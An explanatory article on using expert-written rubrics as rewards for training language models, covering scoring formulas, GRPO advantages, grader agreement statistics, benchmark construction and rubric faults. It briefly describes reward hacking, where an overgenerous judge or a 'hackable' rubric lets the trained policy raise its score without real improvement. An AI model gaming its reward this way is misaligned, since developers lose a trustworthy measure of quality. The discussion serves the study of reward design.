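# Rubrics that encode expert judgment for training AI models: design, comparison, audit and versions

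## What is a rubric, and how does it become a reward?

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for grading an answer. Schoolteachers use rubrics to mark essays, checking the thesis, the evidence and the other criteria in turn, then adding up the points. Developers of large language models also use rubrics, first to test their models and more recently to train them. An expert writes down what a good answer to a given question would contain. A language model checks a new answer against that list, one requirement at a time, and a formula turns the results into a score. Training then pushes another model towards answers that score well. Most experiments so far have been in medicine, science and writing, where a good answer can take many forms.

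### One grade or many criteria

Suppose a physician reads a chatbot's reply to a patient and gives it 6 out of 10. The score doesn't show whether the reply lost points for a wrong dose or a cold tone, and a colleague who also gives it a 6 may have objected to something else. With a rubric, the physician must decide each point separately, such as whether the dose is right and whether the reply mentions the drug interaction. If two physicians disagree, they can see which points they disagree on.

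Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, take three names for this range from educational research. Holistic grading gives one overall judgment. Analytic grading scores several dimensions, such as accuracy and style, separately. Atomic grading reduces every criterion to a statement that is either true or false of the answer. Most rubrics for training are at the atomic end. Yes/no verdicts are easy to add up but coarse, because a nearly adequate explanation must be marked as either meeting the criterion or not.

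One reason to use atomic criteria is that language models answer small questions more accurately than large ones. Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI observed in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) that models were more accurate at spotting a single feature of a reply, such as an apology, than at rating the reply against a whole policy. Accuracy still depended heavily on the size of the grading model. On 518 replies that the researchers had labelled by hand, the smallest grader judged the yes/no statements correctly 44% of the time and the largest 94%.

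Splitting a judgment into pieces also makes it easy to overlook an omission from the answer as a whole, because each check covers only one small part of it. Chen and colleagues cite Zhang (2026), who found that on tasks that demand completeness, a judge that graded the whole answer with a detailed rubric did better than judges that checked one item at a time.

### Why training needs a stand-in for the answer key

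In reinforcement learning, a model writes an answer, receives a numerical score, and changes so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score is easy to compute because a program can compare the final answer with the known one or run the code against tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it has worked very well in both fields.

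When a patient asks whether to worry about a fever, many different replies would be good, and comparing strings cannot separate them from the bad ones. The same is true of legal memos and short stories. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the quality of such an answer depends on several things at once, including factual accuracy, completeness and safety. Chen and colleagues note that the quality of writing is also partly subjective.

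Before rubrics, developers had two stand-ins for human judgment. The older one is a reward model, a network that learns from human choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. It typically needs tens of thousands of these choices. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) objected that nobody can summarise what so many labels add up to, even when a company publishes them. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) add that reward models tend to rely on length and formatting. The other stand-in is a grade from 1 to 10 given by a language model, which doesn't show why the answer earned that grade.

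A rubric falls between a test suite and such a grade. Gunjal and colleagues observe that an answer key is a rubric with only one criterion, "matches the known answer." But *Autorubric* (2026), which describes a framework for rubric grading, notes in a footnote that rubric rewards are interpretable but not deterministically verifiable. A program that compares two numbers returns the same result every time, whereas readers disagree about whether a reply "explains why the symptoms are dangerous."

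### From criteria to a number

A *criterion* is one requirement in the rubric, checked separately from the others. Its *weight* is a number that sets how much it counts, positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should not do. The *judge* is the language model that decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The *policy* is the model being trained, and the *reward* is the single number the policy is trained to increase. Some papers write "item" for criterion and "verifier" for judge. One rubric may serve many prompts, but much recent work uses instance-specific rubrics, each written for a single prompt.

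Mahmoud and colleagues compute the reward like this:

reward = (weights of the positive criteria that the answer meets + absolute weights of the negative criteria that it avoids) ÷ (sum of all absolute weights)

The absolute weight is the weight without its minus sign. An answer can therefore earn credit both for doing what it should and for avoiding what it shouldn't. The division keeps every reward between 0 and 1, so prompts with seven criteria and prompts with twenty are on the same scale. Gunjal and colleagues word their negative criteria as things the answer avoids ("avoids misinformation"), so they need no minus signs, but the two methods give the same reward for the same weights.

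In this invented example, a user tells a medical chatbot about a fever and a stiff neck. Together, these symptoms can be signs of meningitis, which can kill within a day. The rubric has four criteria, and the policy has written four different answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the user to emergency care | +5 | met | met | not met | not met |
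| Explains why the symptoms are dangerous | +3 | met | not met | met | met |
| Asks about confusion or rash | +2 | not met | not met | met | met |
| Recommends a home remedy in place of care | −4 | avoided | avoided | avoided | not avoided |
| Reward | | 12/14 | 9/14 | 9/14 | 5/14 |
| Advantage | | 1.31 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −1.51 |

Without the minus sign, the weights add up to 14, and an answer earns 4 points for not recommending a home remedy. Answer A sends the user to hospital, explains why, and recommends no home remedy, so it earns 5 + 3 + 4 = 12 points. Answer B only sends the user to hospital, so it earns 5 + 4 = 9. Answer C explains the danger and asks about other symptoms but doesn't recommend emergency care, so it also earns 9 (3 + 2 + 4). Answer D does the same as C but also suggests a home remedy, so it earns only 3 + 2 = 5.

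Few doctors would think B and C equally good. B gets the patient to hospital, while C leaves a possible case of meningitis at home with a good explanation. They tie because of the weights (3 + 2 = 5), and the rubric writer could break the tie by raising the weight of emergency care to 7. The scoring is also odd at the bottom of the scale, where a blank reply would get 4 points for recommending no home remedy, only one fewer than D.

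### From reward to training signal

A reward of 9/14 means little by itself, since it might be the best answer the policy can produce or the worst. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, settles the matter by comparison. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on language models for mathematics, introduced the method. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt (64 of them in that paper), every answer gets its reward, and each reward then becomes an advantage:

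advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

In the fever example, the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.178, which gives the last row of the table. An answer's advantage is positive if its score is above the group's mean and negative if it is below. Every token (a word or fragment of a word) in an answer receives the same advantage. Training then makes the wording of A more likely and the wording of D less likely, and has little effect on the wording of B and C.

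The figures in the table come from dividing the sum of squared deviations by 4, the number of answers. Software that divides by 3 instead, as statisticians often do with samples, would give 1.13, 0.09, 0.09 and −1.31, with the same signs as in the table. *OR Else* (Rane, Tyagi and Manry, 2026) lists this choice of divisor, the size of the group and the diversity of its rewards among the factors that affect the estimate.

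GRPO is attractive partly because it saves the resources needed to train a second network. The usual method before it, proximal policy optimization, trains one alongside the policy, typically of comparable size, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. But the policy must then generate more answers to each prompt, because each answer is judged only relative to the others in its group.

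This dependence can have awkward results for a rubric. Answer C never sends the user to emergency care, yet its advantage is positive because D lowers the mean, so training reinforces C slightly. If D were replaced with a second copy of A, C's advantage would fall from 0.10 to −1.00, even though neither C nor the rubric had changed. A criterion that all the answers meet has no effect on the advantages, because it raises every reward and the mean by the same amount. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

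Dividing by the standard deviation also favours questions on which the answers differ little, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. If four answers receive rewards of 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.61, their advantages are −0.58 for the first three and 1.73 for the last. That is larger than the advantage A received for being clearly the best reply to a dangerous symptom. In a long rubric, one wrong verdict on a minor criterion can create a difference of 0.01.

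*Autorubric* reports a small experiment in using rubrics to train a model. It used 402 prompts that tested how well a model follows complicated instructions. Each prompt had an average of 7.44 yes/no criteria, curated by experts. The model was trained on four-fifths of the prompts. On the remaining 81, the mean rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of answers with full marks rose from 21 to 30. This modest gain is probably slightly overstated, because the same 81 prompts were also used to choose which saved version of the model to keep.

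### When two graders disagree

All of this depends on the verdicts "met" and "not met", so papers on rubrics regularly report how often two graders agree, whether both are physicians or one is a language model. They use several statistics for this, which can give very different impressions of the same data.

Suppose two reviewers check one criterion in 100 answers. Each marks 80 answers "met" and 20 "not met", and they agree on 76. Raw agreement is 76%, which sounds respectable. But both reviewers say "met" most of the time, so they would often agree by luck. If each had handed out the same marks at random, they would coincide on "met" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and on "not met" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, or 68% in all. Cohen's kappa subtracts that luck:

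kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.76 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.25

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The value here is low because 68 of the 76 agreements are on "met" and only 8 are on "not met". The second reviewer passed 12 of the 20 answers that the first reviewer failed, which is a poor result if the criterion was meant to catch dangerous advice.

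Kappa depends on how common each verdict is. If each reviewer had marked 50 answers "met", the same 76 agreements would have given a kappa of 0.52. This makes it hard to compare kappas from a rubric full of easy criteria and a demanding one.

Macro-F1 deals with the imbalance between verdicts in another way. Each verdict gets a score, which is twice the number of answers on which both graders gave that verdict, divided by the total number of times the two graders gave it. The score is 2 × 68 ÷ (80 + 80) = 0.85 for "met" and 2 × 8 ÷ (20 + 20) = 0.40 for "not met". Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two scores, 0.625, so the rare verdict counts as much as the common one.

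The difference is clearest with a judge that marks every answer "met". It agrees with the first reviewer on 80 answers, four more than the second reviewer does, but its kappa is 0 and its macro-F1 is 0.44.

A reader has to check which statistic a paper is using, sometimes from one paragraph to the next. Mahmoud and colleagues compared possible training judges with a panel of three stronger models. In medicine, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had 92.1% raw agreement with the panel. For the panel members, they report macro-F1 against human graders, which was between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100. These results can't show whether the training judge is more reliable than the panel, because they use different statistics and compare the models with different graders.

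No single agreement statistic shows whether a judge is too generous or too strict. In the same comparison, a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, agreed with the panel on 61.9% of the medical verdicts. In 37.1% of cases it credited a criterion that the panel rejected, and in 1.0% it did the reverse. An overgenerous judge is especially worrying in training because it allows reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward without making the improvement the reward was meant to measure.

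### Where rubric rewards came from

By 2022 developers were training chatbots against written rules. Mu and colleagues recount that researchers working on DeepMind's Sparrow collected more than 14,000 conversations with human annotations and trained a reward model to detect broken rules. For Constitutional AI, later that year, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced human labels for harmful content with about ten principles in ordinary language. In the first stage, a model criticised and rewrote its own replies, using a randomly drawn principle each time. In the second, a model read pairs of replies and chose the one that better fitted a principle. Those choices were used to train a preference model, which supplied the reward. Bai and colleagues wanted to state the aims of training in a list short enough for people to read, and they conceded that they had picked the principles in a "fairly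 ad hoc" way. However, the same few principles applied to every prompt, and they shaped the policy only indirectly, through the preference model.

OpenAI's rule-based rewards of 2024 were more detailed and more direct. Mu and colleagues objected that a guideline such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model to decide what harmful means. They had also found that some human annotators favoured replies about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which is of no use to people elsewhere. So they broke their safety policy into true-or-false statements, such as that a reply contains a short apology or criticises the user's values. A model estimated the probability that each statement was true of a reply. The reward was a weighted sum of these probabilities plus the score from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness. The researchers fitted the weights to artificial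 examples of better and worse replies. On a measure that combines safety with usefulness, the method scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for training on human feedback. Its rules still applied to broad types of request, such as those the model should refuse, rather than to single prompts. Checklists for single prompts existed by 2024. According to a survey by Chen and colleagues, TICK, a method by Cook and colleagues, broke each instruction into its own yes/no questions and used the results to improve answers without further training. According to the same survey, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the medical benchmark HealthBench in 2025. That year, Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics for individual medical and scientific questions as the reward in GRPO.

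Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, tabulate nineteen methods, of which eight train with GRPO and a ninth with an extension of it. In probabilistic terms, they describe a constitution as a prior, an idea of what counts as quality before anyone has seen the prompt, and a prompt-specific rubric as that idea updated for the prompt. They use this comparison to sort the methods, and note that most of the systems don't calculate such an update.

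In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe a newer line of work in which models write and revise their own rubrics during training. They are enthusiastic about rubrics in general, which they consider better in theory than single scores and harder to game. One of the proofs they cite for this is from Gupta and colleagues (2025), who showed, according to the survey, that for any finite and fixed set of criteria there is some true measure of quality that the set fails to capture. Chen and colleagues count this result against single scores, but as stated it seems to apply at least as directly to a rubric.

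Commercial developers appear to be using rubrics too. Shan and Shao cite the technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, which all mention such criteria in training or data preparation. The DeepSeek-V4 report describes rubric-guided training data for tasks that are hard to verify. The GLM-5 report lists criteria for chat and role play, including creativity and consistency over a long dialogue. Shan and Shao caution that developers often document these practices only partly.

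## How is expert judgment turned into separate criteria?

HealthBench, OpenAI's test for medical chatbots, contains 5,000 conversations. For each one, physicians decided what a good next reply would contain and what would make it worse. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion carries a positive or negative number of points. A conversation has just under ten criteria on average. Most apply only to that conversation, but 34 consensus criteria, which several physicians agreed on, recur across many conversations.

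*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, divides the work in a similar way. Each case has 30 criteria. Some are specific to the patient, such as the reading of a lab test or the choice of treatment. Others are shared across cases and cover matters such as safety and communication, and the physicians had a bank of 73 consensus criteria for these. More complex cases have a higher proportion of specific criteria. Shared criteria save work and let developers compare a model's performance across cases. But a shared criterion like "gives appropriate treatment advice" doesn't specify which drug is appropriate for a pregnant woman with a kidney infection, so someone has to write a criterion for her case that does.

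### Choosing people and questions

Three benchmarks from late 2025 document in more detail how rubrics are written. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains questions in law and finance. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) covers physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains broader research questions for AI agents that search the web and write long reports.

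| Benchmark | Who wrote the criteria | Prompts | Criteria | Per prompt | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 262 physicians | 5,000 | 48,562 | about 10 on average | several physicians agreed on 34 shared criteria |
| PRBench | 182 legal and financial professionals | 1,100 | 19,356 | 10–30 | a second expert edits; an independent expert accepts or rejects each criterion |
| ProfBench | 38 people with science or business degrees | 80 | about 2,450 | about 15–60 | a reviewer marks each criterion "keep" or "improve" |
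| ResearchRubrics | people with a strong technical background | 101 | 2,593 | 20–43 | a second expert works through the draft with its author; a third reviews it alone |

These projects define "expert" differently. For PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues required lawyers to have a law degree, and finance specialists to have a master's degree, a professional charter or at least six years' experience. They checked contributors' CVs, tested them, and let them write only on topics within their expertise. ProfBench's annotators had worked for an average of 5.24 years since their highest degree, and each could contribute at most five tasks. Sharma and colleagues define an expert as someone with a strong background in science or engineering who is good at designing tasks. Their contributors chose subjects they knew but did not have to be specialists in them, so an engineer who reads history could have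 written the rubric for one of the 13 prompts on historical analysis.

The same people usually write the question and the rubric. PRBench's lawyers and financiers drew on their own work and on what clients ask them, and avoided exam questions. The project encouraged them to hint at the jurisdiction, because the right legal answer depends on where the user is. If a question mentioned only "my tenant", the rubric writer would have to guess which country's law applied, and other lawyers could reasonably disagree. ProfBench's annotators wrote tasks they might hand to a junior colleague. Each task required a report of several pages, which partly explains why the rubrics are long. Sharma and colleagues took ideas from user forums and question-and-answer sites.

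### Drafting and checking

A draft rubric starts with what the user explicitly asked for. If the prompt requests a comparison of two products and a recommendation, anyone can write the criteria. Expertise matters more for what the user didn't know to ask. Sharma and colleagues call these implicit requirements, and give the example of an answer about a medical treatment that should mention side effects or costs. Missed implicit requirements and failures to combine information from several sources together made up 45–50% of all the AI agents' failures in ResearchRubrics.

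The writer also lists likely mistakes and gives them negative weights. One PRBench criterion takes points off an answer for discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code. PRBench required writers to place each criterion on a six-level scale, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", before choosing a number between −10 and 10. ProfBench required annotators to justify every criterion in writing, so that they would think about why it belonged there.

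A second person then reads the draft. In ProfBench, reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. Wang and colleagues reasonably present this as a sign of their high standards, but it also shows how often a qualified professional's first draft falls short. PRBench put drafts through more steps. A second expert edited the rubric and sent comments to its author, an automatic procedure checked the criteria against the project's writing rules, and staff inspected a random sample. Finally, a specialist who had not written the task judged whether each criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant. These specialists accepted 93.9% of the criteria.

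That figure covers only the criteria already on the list. A reviewer who answers "agree" or "disagree" to each of 17 criteria isn't asked whether any are missing. Accepting a criterion is also easier than applying it. When two experts graded the same answers to 101 PRBench tasks, Cohen's kappa for their agreement was 0.589. Agreement was much higher on ProfBench, where two additional annotators regraded 1,127 answer-criterion pairs. Fleiss' kappa, a version of the statistic for more than two raters, was 0.912. Both projects asked for criteria that a grader could apply one at a time, so the instructions for writing criteria probably don't explain the gap. The projects also differed in their fields, answers and graders.

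Other teams settle disputes by vote or leave part of the checking to software. In *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), three specialists voted independently on every proposed criterion, and the team dropped any that got fewer than two "keep" votes. The team then merged overlapping criteria and revised the rest using the specialists' comments. A majority rule removes eccentric demands, but it also removes a correct point that only one of the three recognised. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, a general reasoning test from Meta, ran several judge models on their draft rubrics and rewrote criteria on which the judges repeatedly reported low confidence. This catches vague wording but would miss a clearly worded criterion that is wrong, such as one that demands the wrong dose.

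### Four rules for wording a criterion

PRBench and GIM give rubric writers similar rules, which come down to four requirements. A criterion should ask for only one thing, and the judge should be able to see whether the answer contains it. The criterion should include everything the judge needs to know, and it shouldn't repeat what another criterion already rewards or penalises. The side AB example below comes from Patel and colleagues.

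| Rule | Faulty criterion | Repaired criterion |
|---|---|---|
| One requirement | "Sends the user to emergency care and explains why" | "Sends the user to emergency care"; separately, "Explains why the symptoms are dangerous" |
| Observable in the answer | "Considers the patient's location" | "Asks for the patient's location" |
| Understandable without outside knowledge | "Calculates the length of side AB" | "Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters" |
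| Independent of the others | "Mentions the drug interaction" (+5) alongside "Fails to mention the drug interaction" (−5) | "Mentions the drug interaction", once, with the intended weight |

With the first faulty criterion, an answer that sends the user to hospital but gives no explanation gets the same verdict as an answer that does neither. With the second, the judge may try to guess what a model was thinking. With the third, a judge who can't do the geometry may pass a wrong length, so the grade depends on the judge's own ability. In the last row, an answer loses ten points for a single omission where the author may have meant it to lose five.

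ProfBench applies the third rule strictly. Following an earlier benchmark, it gives its judge the criterion and the answer but not the question. The judge therefore cannot use a criterion that only makes sense alongside the question, such as "answers the second part correctly".

The rules are hard to follow even for people who teach them. In a PRBench sample task about keeping a bank's liquidity above the legal minimum during a crisis, one 10-point criterion requires the answer to state all four listed steps, so an answer with three earns none of the points. ProfBench's sample style criterion is "Present findings clearly to allow for effective use", and two careful graders could easily disagree about whether a report meets it.

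Rewording a criterion to make it easier to judge can also change its meaning and exclude good answers that its author hadn't thought of. For example, "asks for the patient's location" is much easier to judge than "considers the patient's location". But a reply to a feverish traveller could explain what to do in a malaria region and what to do elsewhere, without asking anything. That reply considers the location, perhaps more helpfully than a question would, but fails the reworded criterion. Adding "or gives separate advice for malaria regions" would make the criterion fairer, but it would no longer be a single requirement.

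Sharma and colleagues measured how the wording of criteria affects agreement between a language-model judge and human graders. Many of their criteria include short examples in brackets, such as a policy the answer might name. For yes/no verdicts, these examples raised macro-F1, the measure of agreement, by 1.2 to 2.8 points out of 100. When a language model expanded the criteria with qualifiers and further examples, macro-F1 fell by 19 to 22 points. On reports by Google's research agent, it fell from 76.0 to 56.4.

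They attribute the drop to changes in meaning and emphasis, and conclude that automatic expansion can't replace expert editing. The experiment may support only a narrower conclusion. If the human grades were still based on the original wording, the judge could have applied the longer criteria faithfully and still disagreed with the humans, because the longer criteria had a different meaning. Either way, a developer who has a model "clarify" an expert's rubric should expect the criteria to change.

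### A catalogue of faults

For some time, developers judged rubrics mainly by their results, such as whether a model trained with one improved. But those results also depend on the quality of the judge and the task. In *RIFT*, Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) set out to describe what goes wrong in the rubric itself. They took 85 rubrics from five sources. People wrote the rubrics in AdvancedIF and ResearchRubrics, and language models generated those in WildChecklists, OpenRubrics and AutoRubrics.

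Three experts worked through the rubrics in four batches using grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers derive categories from the material. They first wrote free-form criticisms of the first batch, and GPT-5.2 proposed initial categories based on these. The experts then labelled rubrics with the categories, noted faults that didn't fit any of them, and met to revise the list before starting the next batch. They stopped when they found no new types of fault in new rubrics. The final list has eight types of fault in three groups. Reliability failures make verdicts inconsistent. Content validity failures mean the rubric measures the wrong thing or leaves something out. Consequential validity failures make the score less useful, for example by inviting reward hacking.

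| Group | Fault | What is wrong | Kappa | Human-written rubrics | Model-written rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Subjective | uses terms like "clear" or "engaging" without anchoring them | 0.59 | 52.6% | 86.7% |
| Reliability | Non-atomic | bundles several requirements | 0.54 | 26.3% | 60.0% |
| Reliability | Ungrounded | requires fact-checking but doesn't supply the facts | 0.73 | 42.1% | 46.7% |
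| Content validity | Misaligned or rigid | grades the wrong goal or is needlessly strict | 0.57 | 63.2% | 20.0% |
| Content validity | Missing criteria | omits at least one expected requirement | 0.69 | 47.4% | 36.7% |
| Consequential validity | Hackable | makes a top score easy without better quality | 0.74 | 0.0% | 13.3% |
| Consequential validity | Low signal | gives good and bad answers nearly the same score | 0.86 | 21.1% | 40.0% |
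| Consequential validity | Redundant | rewards or penalises the same thing more than once | 0.70 | 26.3% | 23.3% |

The annotators reached the same decision in 87% of pairwise comparisons. Qi and colleagues report a mean kappa of 0.64, although the eight values in their table average 0.68. The agreement rates for individual faults take only three values, 80.0%, 86.7% and 93.3%, which suggests that the final round covered few rubrics, perhaps as few as ten. The experts agreed least often on whether a rubric was misaligned or too rigid, which is understandable because lawyers can disagree about how much precision is necessary.

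The last two columns show the same trade-off as the location example. Rubrics written by people were vague or bundled less often than those written by models, but misaligned or too rigid more than three times as often. Models wrote broad requirements that excluded few good answers but often failed to separate good answers from bad. Both groups often left out criteria.

These percentages count rubrics with at least one such fault, so the long lists in ResearchRubrics, which average 26 criteria, had more chances to contain one than a short checklist. The people and the models also wrote for different tasks, and a fairer comparison would have both write rubrics for the same prompts. Still, more than half of the human-written rubrics in the sample contained subjective terms, even though human authors and reviewers had been through every rubric in ResearchRubrics at least twice.

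The faults are weakly linked to bad grading. For two of the model-written sources, Qi and colleagues checked whether a judge using the rubric preferred the same answer as a human. Rubrics that led to a different choice had 3.66 of the eight faults on average, compared with 3.15 for the others. The correlation was 0.162, so the number of faults explains less than 3% of the variation in agreement. A judge using a rubric with several faults can still pick the better of two answers, especially if one is much worse.

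Qi and colleagues also tried to detect the faults automatically in 50 more rubrics. They gave GPT-5.2 the list of faults, asked it to label each rubric, and compared this method with three indirect signals, such as how much different models disagreed when they used the rubric to choose between answers. They measured success with F1, the score for each verdict that macro-F1 averages. The highest F1 was 0.86, for GPT-5.2 on subjective wording.

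This result is less impressive than it sounds because subjective wording is so common. If each of the five sources supplied ten of the 50 rubrics, and the faults were as frequent as in the table, about 73% of the rubrics would have subjective wording. A program that labelled every rubric "subjective" would then score 0.84. GPT-5.2 was more useful for detecting misaligned or rigid rubrics, where it scored 0.75 and labelling every rubric as faulty would score about 0.54. It scored zero on hackable rubrics. An indirect signal reached 0.40 there, but there were too few examples to conclude much from that. Hackability is the fault that anyone who wants to use a rubric for training would most like to detect, and for now detecting it still requires a human reader.

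### When a model writes the first draft

The main reason to involve a model in writing criteria is to save experts' time. A ProfBench task took its annotator 10 to 20 hours. GIM took about 11 hours per problem, including review. ResearchRubrics took more than 2,800 hours for 101 prompts, or about 28 hours each. A benchmark may need only a hundred prompts, but training often uses thousands. At ten hours each, 5,000 prompts would take one person more than twenty years of full-time work.

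Models can draft rubrics in seconds that look like an expert's, but how close the resemblance is depends on whether wording or meaning is compared. In *RubricRAG* (2026), models wrote rubrics for prompts from HealthBench and ResearchRubrics. Rubrics written without examples shared little wording with the human ones, and another model rated their similarity in meaning as only moderate. Showing the model human rubrics for similar questions made its drafts more like the human ones. Fine-tuning on human rubrics increased the overlap in wording without a matching increase in similarity of meaning.

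Comparing the wording of two rubrics may be the wrong test, because differently worded rubrics can reward the same answers. A common alternative is to grade a set of answers with both rubrics and correlate the scores, but the scores might correlate because both rubrics favour longer answers, which tend to cover more points. In ResearchRubrics, the correlation between length and score was roughly 0.24 to 0.28 for two of the three agents. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) proposes a more direct check, which is to edit an answer so that it satisfies or violates one rubric, then compare the scores from both. If deleting a warning about a drug interaction lowers the score on the physician's rubric but doesn't change the score on the generated one, the generated rubric does not reward the warning, even if the two rubrics look similar.

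Several teams have a model draft the criteria and experts correct them. *MedRealMM* (2026), which uses real online consultations in China, starts from the physician's actual reply. A model turns the reply into a draft rubric. Physicians then point out missing criteria, wrong weights and overlooked risks, such as a misread image or an unsafe recommendation. A second model revises the rubric, and this repeats until the physicians approve it. They also loosen or delete criteria that follow the original reply too closely, since a different reply could be just as good.

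Sharma and colleagues didn't allow models to suggest criteria because they suspected that people who start from a model's draft would stay close to it. ProfBench banned models from every stage of the annotation. The worry is plausible, because correcting what is on the page is easier than noticing what is missing, but neither project measured the size of the effect. One could measure it by giving the same cases to two groups of physicians, one with a draft and one with a blank page, and counting the requirements that only the second group includes. Qi and colleagues still recommend combining models' broad coverage with experts' corrections. There may be little choice for large training sets, but the model's draft will still influence which criteria end up in the rubric.

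### What experts can't put on a list

All these procedures assume that experts can say what they look for. People in education have long doubted this, including Sadler, who wrote about university grading in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009). In notes for a talk on the subject, Sadler says that analytic grading fixes its criteria in advance, while holistic grading first judges the work as a whole and then gives the reasons. He argues that analytic grading, though widespread, has weak theoretical support and often leads to unsound judgments.

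The objection applies to the earlier rubric for a fever and stiff neck. A reply could earn full marks even if the advice to go to hospital came in the ninth paragraph, after a long history of meningitis vaccines. A physician would see at once that this is a poor reply for a frightened person. The rubric writer could add the criterion "puts the advice to seek emergency care first", but might not think of it until seeing such a reply.

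Studies of surgeons have measured how much experts leave out when they describe their work. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) found that surgeons who described a complex procedure from memory left out almost 70% of what a novice would need to know, without realising it. With practice, they had begun to make many decisions automatically and no longer noticed them. Structured interviews that asked about each action and decision recovered more. In a separate experiment, surgeons describing a neck operation gave an average of 20 of its 46 steps without prompts and 31 with them, so about a third were still missing.

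These numbers don't apply directly to rubrics. A surgeon who describes an operation from memory has a harder task than a physician who reads a case and lists what the reply should say, without having to explain how to do everything. But the omissions that concerned Clark and colleagues included judgments and decisions, which a rubric is also supposed to capture. The interviews suggest that asking an expert "what would you check next, and why?" will probably bring out more than asking for a list of criteria. ProfBench's written justifications are a mild version of this.

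Experts who can't list every criterion in advance can often say which of two answers is better, and the difference may reveal a criterion they hadn't put into words. For example, a physician who prefers the short reply to the one with the vaccine history will soon explain that the urgent advice should come first. This is close to Sadler's holistic order, in which judgment comes before reasons. OpenRubrics, one of the sources in RIFT, builds its rubrics by contrasting preferred answers with rejected ones. WildChecklists instead starts from mistakes that models have made.

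*Rubricon* (2026) grades real example answers with several draft rubrics, keeps the drafts that distinguish well between the answers, fills gaps and removes misleading criteria. It recommends this over asking a model to criticise its own rubric, because the results depend partly on how the criteria work in use. It still recommends that human experts review and improve every rubric, which it says takes far less time than writing one from scratch. Some methods repeat the comparison during training, as the model's answers change.

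Comparing answers can also produce misleading criteria. If people preferred the longer answers in a sample, a model asked to explain why may propose "gives a detailed explanation", which describes the sample accurately but rewards padding in later answers. In RIFT, rubrics derived from data also had the most subjective wording. They had slightly fewer missing criteria than the human-written rubrics (36.7% against 47.4%), but the two groups covered different tasks and the samples were small.

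The reply also covers only differences between the answers collected. If four answers to a feverish traveller all fail to ask about malaria, comparing them won't produce that criterion. A physician has to supply it from experience, but may ask about malaria so routinely that they don't think to mention it. Better models make this harder because their answers have fewer obvious defects to learn from. *Rubricon* says it is unknown whether its rubrics will still separate good answers from bad ones once models improve beyond those tested.

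## How should the criteria be weighted and combined?

The usual way to combine criteria is a weighted sum, which lets an answer make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting enough lesser ones. This is how answers B and C tied in the fever example. Answer C explains the danger but never sends the patient to hospital, while answer B sends the patient to hospital without explaining the danger.

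A weighted sum also double-counts criteria that overlap. Suppose a second author adds the criterion "Tells the user what makes these symptoms serious" (+3), not noticing that the rubric already asks for an explanation. The weights now add up to 17. C meets the new criterion and B doesn't, so C scores 12/17 and B 9/17. Nobody intended an explanation to count for more than emergency care, but it is now worth 6 points and emergency care 5.

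Developers have several alternatives, and each makes a score easier or harder for an auditor to check.

| Method | What it assumes | What an auditor has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Experts assign points | Experts can say how much one criterion is worth relative to another | Redo the addition and ask the experts to justify the points |
| Importance labels become fixed numbers | Criteria with the same label matter equally on every prompt | Redo the addition and check both the labels and the conversion |
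| Equal weights | Differences in importance are small or don't affect the ranking much | Count the criteria met and look for duplicates |
| Weights estimated from data | The data resemble the answers that the rubric will score | Obtain the data and the fitted model, then repeat the estimate |
| A judge sees all the criteria and gives one score | The judge balances the criteria sensibly and consistently | Rerun the judge, since no arithmetic links the score to the criteria |
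| Veto | Some failures are too serious to offset, and the judge detects them reliably | Check the vetoing verdict with special care, because it can decide the whole score |

### A weighted sum or one overall score?

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues compared a weighted sum with an overall score from a judge. They collected about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science ones, guided by a reference answer to each question. The rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average, each labeled essential, important, optional or pitfall. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, which wrote 16 answers to each prompt for GPT-4o-mini to judge.

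In the "explicit" version, the judge checked each criterion separately. A formula then gave 1.0 for meeting an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall, and divided the sum by the total available. In the "implicit" version, the judge saw the whole rubric with its labels and returned a whole number from 1 to 10. In the three main baselines, the judge graded the answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric, graded it against the reference answer, or used the same few general criteria for every prompt.

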